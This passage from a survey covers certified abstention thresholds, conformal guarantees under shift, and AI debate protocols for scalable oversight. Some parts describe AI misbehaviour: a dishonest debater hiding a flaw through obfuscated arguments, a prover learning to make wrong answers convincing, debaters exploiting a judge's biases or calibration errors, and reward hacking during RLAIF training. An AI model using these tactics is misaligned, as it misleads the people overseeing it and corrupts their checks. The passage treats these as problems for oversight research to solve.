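Risk control directly limits the error rate among the answered questions. Suppose the target is 10%. The developer lists thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate for each. The table uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the highest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few errors.

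| Answers above the threshold | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 24 | 8% | 11.1% |

The developer stops at the first threshold whose limit is above 10% and uses the one before it, so the system answers about 40% of questions. This procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance. A developer who checks every threshold and takes the loosest that passes gives bad thresholds more chances to pass by luck, so each threshold needs a stricter limit.

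Both guarantees hold for any score, however miscalibrated. A bad score leads to more abstention or larger sets, but not to more errors than the guarantee allows. Both do require future cases to resemble the sample. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson limit requires slightly more: independent draws from one distribution.

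The sample size also limits how low the target error rate can be. Even if all 500 answers were right, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.6%. Certifying an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers with no errors, so this method is a poor fit for rare disasters.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) applied risk control to seven open models, using semantic entropy as the score. When it answered every question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B got 21% wrong. With a target error rate of 10%, it answered 77% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 57% and got 4.3% of those wrong. For Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of all questions wrong, the method couldn't certify a 5% target in any of 100 random splits of the data.

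Their theorem corrects for the number of thresholds, but the algorithm they ran doesn't. It also continues after a threshold fails, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

This kind of shortcut may matter in practice. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a standard version that takes the loosest of 100 thresholds that passes, again without a correction. The measured error rate exceeded the 10% target in 9% to 11% of trials, depending on the model, although the method is supposed to limit this to 5% of trials. They attribute the excess to the small sample of about 586 labelled answers, but the Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for samples of any size. The missing correction and random variation in the test data are more likely causes.

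The labels also have to be right. Zollo and colleagues use agreement between two samples when they have no labels, but agreement can't replace labels here. In the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested, 68% of confident errors overall came back unchanged on resampling. If the same were true of Qwen3-8B, and its right answers always came back unchanged, agreement would count only about 8% of its confident answers as wrong. Risk control would then certify that these answers meet a 10% error target, although 26% of them are wrong.

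### Averages, groups and single answers

An average error rate of 10%, like average calibration, can hide a much higher error rate in one group. For example, the average is 10% if the error rate is 5% on 90% of the answered questions and 55% on the other 10%. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the 10% target in up to 47% of trials.

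Their remedy certifies a separate threshold for each group, dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among the groups. It checks each question against the threshold for its own group first, then against the more general ones. On a set of school science questions, this kept the error rate below 10% in all 500 trials for two of three models. But Qwen3-4B answered only 48% of the questions, compared with 85% under the single threshold.

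Most of these tests defined difficulty by the model's own confidence rather than by independent features such as topic or type of user. When another model's scores defined difficulty, the single threshold still failed. Each additional group needs its own labelled data. If five groups split a 5% chance of failure equally, certifying a 10% error target in one group takes at least 44 labelled answers without an error.

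These methods cannot give a guarantee for each individual answer, because the sample contains no labelled copies of a new question. Such a guarantee would require a further assumption about how similar questions behave, such as the local generalisation assumption in the mentor theorems.

### When new cases differ from the sample

When only the mix of inputs changes, the reweighting that corrects calibration can also restore the conformal guarantee, provided the density ratios are correct. Each labelled case, and the new case, gets a weight equal to its density ratio. The cut-off is then the result at which the running total of weights, starting from the smallest result, reaches 90% of the total weight, instead of the 451st smallest result.

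The guarantee can become uninformative when a few cases have most of the weight. Suppose specialist questions make up 1% of the 500 old questions but all of the new ones. Five old questions then have a density ratio of 100, and the other 495 have a ratio of zero. A new result has a one-in-six chance of being higher than all five, so no cut-off among them can guarantee 90% coverage, and the set has to include every option.

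Another bound covers any kind of shift, including a change in which answers are right. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The probability that the set contains the right option therefore falls by at most d. A 90% guarantee falls to 80% when d = 0.1 and to 0% when d = 0.9. Barber and colleagues (2023), whom Kotte cites for relaxing exchangeability, prove a more general version that lets developers give more weight to old cases they expect to resemble the new one.

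The loss is larger for risk control, because the error rate covers only the answered questions. If the system answered a share a of the old cases with an error rate of at most α, then

new error rate ≤ α + d/a.

In the worst case, the shift replaces accepted right answers with wrong ones that the system also accepts, and these make up a share d of all cases. In the example with 500 answers, where α is 10% and a is 40%, a distance d of 0.1 raises the limit on the error rate to 35%, and a distance of 0.36 raises it to 100%.

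Distances between collections of text can easily be this large. If a classifier can distinguish old questions from new ones with 95% accuracy on an equal mix, d is at least 0.9. English and Swahili questions are even easier to distinguish. The system may still work well on the new questions, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

A sharper bound uses a distance that compares only the scores and whether the answers are right. However, estimating that distance requires labelled answers from the new source, and a developer who has those can use them to choose a new threshold instead.

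### Certified thresholds tested under shift

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often certified thresholds fail on new kinds of data. It used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to pick answers from a list of options. The nine shifted test sets included bank customers' requests with 77 options, news stories with changed topic frequencies, and familiar questions with reworded options. With three training runs, there were 27 tests per model. The target error rate was 10%. Each cell gives the smaller model's result first.

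| Method | Tests above 10% | Average share answered | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets with a single option | 14 / 9 | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% |
| Certified threshold on the highest option probability | 15 / 5 | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% |
| Certified threshold on a learned risk score | 5 / 3 | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% |

Both certified methods used the same procedure and the same labelled data, including two shifted datasets that weren't in the tests. Their scores ranked errors about equally well. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the highest probability doesn't work across tasks with very different numbers of options. The learned score includes the number of options to account for this. Ranking answers well within each task therefore isn't enough when all tasks share a single threshold.

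The learned score still failed badly in some cases. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong, the smaller model abstained on only 36% of the questions and the larger one on 17%. In another test, simulated streams of familiar questions switched to exam questions from MMLU. After the switch, the error rate exceeded 10% in 98% of the streams for the smaller model and in all of them for the larger one. When an automatic alarm triggered a move to a more cautious system with a stricter threshold, these shares fell to 44% and 84%.

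At a 5% target, Saeed and colleagues' full system abstained on every familiar question in five of six runs, because the 400 labelled answers set aside for certification were too few. It had no failures on the shifted tests at this target only because it answered almost nothing. At the 10% target, applying the stricter of two thresholds, one from familiar data and one from shifted data, gave the fewest failures among the useful methods (three and two out of 27). The team found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

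Kotte found a similar contrast between familiar and new data. The study tested six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, with several confidence scores. At targets of up to 20%, the most powerful method could certify a threshold in only 11% of 716 combinations, mainly because the models made too many errors to begin with. But certified thresholds were reliable on data from the same source, where only one of 409 exceeded its target on the test half over five random splits.

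When Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another, 14 of 16 exceeded the 10% target error rate. The models' overall error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84%. Kotte argues that reweighting couldn't have helped, because any method would have to abstain on the same minimum share of questions. That minimum limits how many questions a system can answer, but it doesn't prevent a reweighted threshold from meeting the target by abstaining more.

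An adaptive method, which adjusts the threshold after each answer, also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers, though it reduced failures from 15 of 25 cases to one when the shift was gradual. However, the update formula printed in the paper lowers the confidence threshold when errors are too frequent, which would make the system answer more often. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the failed transfers are weak evidence about adaptive methods in general.

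A third method stayed within the target error rate in all 16 transfers. It monitors the error rate and answers only while the evidence indicates that it can meet the target, but it needs feedback on whether each answer was right, including the answers it withheld. Kotte proves that this requirement is hard to avoid. If a system gets feedback only on the answers it gives, no method that ever answers can guarantee the target when the data can shift arbitrarily. A customer-service system, for example, would need someone to check the replies it didn't send.

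Some guarantees are weak even without distribution shift. *SIFT* (2026), which presents a method for checking models' written reasoning, proves that its abstention threshold meets the target as the number of labelled cases goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no definite limit for a sample of 500.

### Checking answers with a second model

A threshold can't fix a poor ranking, so some researchers look for a better signal. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, defends its answer to another, the verifier. The prover breaks its argument into three to five claims that the verifier can check separately. The verifier then accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover can respond or change its answer. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

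They tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. For comparison, they sampled eight answers to each question from Sonnet and reported an answer only when all eight agreed.

| Condition for reporting an answer | Questions answered | Right among those | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
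| Verifier accepts | 77% | 84.2% | About 3 |
| Verifier accepts after at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | About 6 |
| Eight samples agree | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Verifier accepts after a challenge and eight samples agree | 54% | 96.3% | About 14 |

Taking eight samples worked better than using the verifier alone, but required more calls. The two methods also catch different errors. On 12 questions, all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer, and the verifier that had to issue a challenge rejected 8 of those answers.

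The protocol has no formal guarantee, but developers could treat the verdict as a score and apply risk control to it. In the first row of the table, 24 of the 152 answers the verifier accepted were wrong. From those counts, developers could certify with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers to similar questions is at most about 22%.

On harder questions, accepted answers can be less likely to be right than the others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the same two models were right on 15% of the accepted answers and 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged arguments it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, was right on 59% of accepted answers and 31% of the others.

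Sedoc and colleagues describe such a reversal as a warning sign that developers can detect without knowing the right answers. But developers must know the right answers to calculate the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers, so they would again need labelled questions from the new source. The protocol also assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer. If developers trained the prover to persuade the verifier, it could learn to make wrong answers convincing, and accepted answers could become much less reliable.

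## Debate in which one side assigns probabilities

An unopposed prover can get a wrong answer accepted by making it convincing. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that one AI system defend an answer and another attack it, in front of a human judge who couldn't have found the answer alone. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one it thinks is false, and they repeat this until the judge can check the remaining claim. Developers train both systems to win, which gives the opponent a reason to expose flaws in the answer.

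This design uses no probabilities, so its proof doesn't need calibration. The proof does assume that the judge is always right about the final claim and, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A 2024 version called doubly-efficient debate works with limited computing power, but the defender has to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

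### Flaws that neither side can find

When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can split a question into parts so that the argument must contain a flaw but neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

The standard example is factoring. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but there is no publicly known efficient way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two large primes. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, although exactly one does. The opponent knows from the fast test that the claim is false, but can only guess which range to challenge. The debater then divides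 that range into ten, and so on for about 300 rounds, until a single number remains for the judge to check. The opponent's chance of guessing right every time is about 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the debater almost certainly wins despite making a false claim.

### The protocol

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and the prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong. Earlier forms of debate required the opponent to find the flaw in an argument.

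1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers, such as "most of them must be true".
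3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and the rule combines them into a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If the prover said "too low", it earns the result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse. "About right" earns nothing.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they go back to step 2 with the estimator's probability for it.
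6. After d rounds of splitting, the human judge decides the last subclaim. The prover earns or loses the difference between the verdict and the estimator's probability, in the same way as in step 4.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover must also supply the facts for the final check without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor them to the question.

In the factoring example, the estimator can now express uncertainty about where the factor is. It assigns zero probability to the number being prime, so the prover earns nothing in step 1. It then gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of being the only one that contains a factor, and so a 90% chance of being free of factors. If that 90% is right on average over many such numbers, the prover can't profit from it. If the judge could check a whole range, a prover that always answered "too low" would gain 0.1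 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average of zero.

### Both halves of the theorem

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each stage. This factor is the stability parameter, which limits how much errors in the subclaims can grow on their way to the conclusion. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the stages have weights of 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, with the last weight applying to the human check.

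The first half of the theorem, completeness, protects an honest prover. If the prover knows the right answers to the question and all the subclaims, and its argument is ρ-stable, then its expected payoff is at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256, or about 0.004.

Suppose the right answer is yes and the estimator gives it only 60%. This error of 0.4 lowers the prover's expected first reward by 0.4/256, or about 0.0016. To be consistent, the estimator must now give the subclaims probabilities that produce a yes only 60% of the time. Because the argument is stable, at least one of those probabilities must be off by 0.1 or more. The prover picks that subclaim, and the same reasoning gives an error of at least 0.025 in the next round and 0.00625 in the one after. The human check has a weight of 1, so the prover gains at least 0.00625 there, four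 times what it lost at the start. The estimator can't avoid a loss by correcting itself earlier, because it also loses 0.4/64, or 0.00625, for an inconsistency of 0.4 in the first split.

Soundness, the second half, limits a dishonest prover. For every prover there is an estimator, needing only a limited amount of extra computation, that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

P(prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

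where η is the amount that the prover can gain from errors in the estimator's probabilities. A prover that is right 90% of the time therefore gets at most 0.9/256 + η. If η is small enough, answering correctly pays better.

The first version of the paper had an error in this theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the July 2026 version. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities for the subclaims, while the corrected one uses each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong and allows the errors to be related in any way. For example, an argument that needs all four of its subclaims has ρ = 4. If each subclaim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the argument fails 20% of the time.

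### How accurate the estimator has to be

The estimator can be unsure which subclaims are true, as long as its probabilities satisfy a form of outcome indistinguishability in which the tests are computations that use the prover's own strategy a few times. This is enough because the prover can't benefit from an error it can't detect.

The proof constructs such an estimator by online gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections. The method starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test distinguishes these probabilities from the truth by δ or more, the method shifts them to reduce the difference, then looks for another test. With q subclaims, this takes at most 9 · 2^q / δ² corrections in each round of the debate. The table's figures are for ρ = 4, ten subclaims per split and a target of more than 90% correct answers.

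| | One round of splitting | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Final facts the argument can cover | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest prover's assured payoff | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| Allowed gain from the estimator's errors, η | 0.00125 | 0.00008 |
| Allowed margin in each comparison, δ | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |
| Most corrections needed per round | 53 billion | 74 trillion |

The limit on η is ε/ρ^(d+1), as given earlier, which is 0.02/256 for a 90% target at depth 3. The proof divides η among 2d + 1 comparisons to get δ. The required computation grows with 1/δ², so raising the target from 90% to 95% quadruples it. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by about 65,000, because the estimator has to handle every combination of answers.

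The prover must also be able to give a stable, correct argument for nearly every question. At depth 3, the theorem allows it to fail on only about one question in 12,800, because the prover can lose far more in a single failed debate than the 1/256 it gains from a successful one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this construction in practice, because each correction compares the estimator with the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training might not find it. They suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so it can keep up with the prover's current strategy.

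They also say that developers can judge whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, but the differences are tiny. If payoffs vary by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring the average to within 0.00008 takes about 1.6 million debates.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument for a false answer still fails. The drawback is that an unstable argument for a true answer can fail too.

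Suppose 50 out of 99 studies support a drug, and a prover truthfully claims that most do. The debate has one round of splitting, with ρ set to 4. The estimator says the claim is certainly false because exactly one of the 50 favourable studies is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The estimator therefore gives each one a 98% chance of being right. The prover can pick any one of them and prove that it is right, but this earns only 0.02, less than the 1/16 (0.0625) assured for a stable argument.

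If 66 studies supported the drug, the estimator would have to claim that 17 of them were wrong, giving each only a 74% chance of being right. The prover would then earn 0.26 at the human check. Setting ρ to 50 would make the argument work with 50 studies, but it would lower the allowed η from 0.00125 to 0.000008.

A prover needs only one stable argument for each answer, and training should teach it to use that one. But for some true claims, the prover may not be able to find a stable argument. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest.

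### Replacing the probabilities with random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments without an estimator. In its protocol, the first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater either wins immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities computed from the rule that combines the answers.

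If the first debater says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so a random pick has about a one-in-four chance of finding one. With three rounds of splitting, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/64, so 293 debates are enough to catch a liar 99% of the time. Checking everything could mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

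This removes the need for calibrated estimates. The guarantee also holds for each question, not only on average, and each debater can do its best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with far fewer than about ρ^d checks if it can learn about human judgement only by asking the judge questions.

The protocol still needs a very reliable judge. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, and one rejection was enough to lose, an honest debater would pass 293 independent checks only 5% of the time.

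### A judge who makes mistakes

Both protocols define the right answer as the one that follows from the judge's verdicts. If the judge is wrong, the theorems still hold, but the protocols reward the wrong answer. Nayebi names a correct and unbiased judge as one of debate's critical assumptions.

Stability gives some protection. If the judge's verdict on each final question is wrong with probability at most β, the main conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ^d · β. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a 0.1% error rate on final questions can become 6.4% for the conclusion, and a 1% rate can become 64%. The prover can also steer the debate towards questions that the judge tends to get wrong, so β has to bound the error rate on those questions, not just on an average one.

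The way a debater presents an argument can sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by making them longer or adding jargon. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one language model, so an average change of style would probably matter less. The judges also had to weigh a whole case, which is harder than checking one narrow fact at the end of a recursive debate.

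Wrong verdicts from the judge can cause a much larger number of mistakes during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels need cause only about k extra mistakes, plus terms that matter less in the long run. In learning from debate, there are cases where k wrong verdicts force on the order of m · k mistakes, where m is the number that the best learner would make with a perfect judge. The paper models debates without probabilities, so the result doesn't apply directly to the estimator.

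### Could a language model be the estimator?

Nobody seems to have published experiments with an estimator trained for this protocol. An existing language model would be a poor substitute, because the prover can exploit any ordinary calibration error. If the prover knows how often subclaims with a given estimate turn out true, it can always bet in the right direction, and its average gain at the human check is exactly the estimator's expected calibration error (ECE) on the subclaims the prover picks.

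An ECE of 0.01 would therefore let a dishonest prover gain 0.01, more than twice the gain that the theorem guarantees an honest prover at depth 3. Even the best-calibrated base model in Huang and colleagues' comparison had an ECE of 0.017, and post-training makes overconfidence worse. The theorem would no longer guarantee honesty, although the prover wouldn't necessarily lie, since an honest prover can exploit the same errors. Training could make an estimator much better than an off-the-shelf model, because every error that the prover exploits lowers the estimator's reward, but it may not reduce the error to 0.00001.

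Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking the probabilities from repeated samples or from token probabilities. In tests of language models as judges outside debate, asking the model to state a probability has worked better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's probabilities with the outcomes of 490 comparisons. Averaged over bins, the judge's token probabilities were off by 0.27 and its stated probabilities by 0.12. When the token probability of the first option winning was below 20%, it averaged 3%, but the first option won 31% of the time. A prover that always said "too low" in such cases would gain about 0.28 on average.

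*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found better calibration with stated confidence on three benchmarks. Recent flagship models kept their accuracy when they stated a confidence, while older ones lost some. Calibration varies greatly between judges and settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) measured calibration errors from 0.052 to 0.374 for models judging attempts at coding problems.

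Debating may make a model's estimates worse. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked debating models to estimate their chance of winning. When different models debated each other, their average estimate rose from 73% at the opening to 83% at the close, although two opponents' chances can't add up to more than 100%. When the researchers told models debating a copy of themselves that each side had a 50% chance, the average still rose from 50% to 57%. This evidence is indirect because an estimator judges its opponent's claims, not its own chance of winning.

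### What debate does to human confidence

People seem to be better calibrated after hearing both sides than after hearing only one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Participants either watched two AI systems debate or questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

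| | Accuracy, before → after | Brier score, after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% → 70% | 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61% → 60% | 0.335 |

Lower Brier scores are better. The score after debate is still not good, since stating 50% every time would give 0.25, and stating 70% every time would give 0.21 at the same accuracy. People were most overconfident when they stated more than 80%.

Earlier experiments had similar results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges' final decisions had an expected calibration error of 0.11 after debates between people, and that judges were overconfident when a single human adviser argued for an answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), accuracy and Brier scores varied less from judge to judge with debate than with a single adviser.

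Judges' confidence after a debate can also be used to filter their judgements. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on debates about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the participants started with a false belief, and debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of judgements after the debate were right. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75%, but left 28% of the judgements. If these participants meant their confidence scores as probabilities, they were still overconfident by at least 10 points on average.

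### Debate with language models as judges

Language models gained less from the same debates. In Carro and colleagues' tests without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly.

Whether debate helps may depend on whether the critic knows something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals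 made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative.

Judging is harder when debaters are trained, because they can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic kept the verdicts tied to correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

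That success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without this limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct. The reward was the share of eight judge samples that favoured the solution, so it worked like a probability. Kenton and colleagues measured how well the verdicts correlated with correctness, not whether a solution favoured by 75% of the samples had a 75% chance of being correct.

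One alternative to debate requires the advisers to be calibrated. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI advisers look for the source of their disagreement and can change sides. Weaker models then judged expert-level questions with 62.1% accuracy, against 49.2% after a standard debate. The paper states a theorem that this method beats debate for weak judges if both advisers are "reasonably calibrated". The theorem relies on a bound of 4β on an adviser's error rate, where β is meant to be the adviser's Brier score. As printed, however, β compares the adviser's confidence with its own choice, so an adviser that is certain of a wrong answer has a score of zero. The bound works if β compares confidence with the truth, but even then a Brier score of 0.25 allows an error rate of 100%.

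### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one in which debate training helps produce an honest system. According to Elasky and colleagues, this safety case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

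The prover-estimator theorem addresses obfuscated arguments if a good enough estimator can be trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch has many other gaps, including systematic human errors and the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims. The experiments by Elasky and by Kenton and their colleagues give some support to the assumption about the reward, but only on tasks where a program can check the answers, and debate would be most useful where no such check exists.
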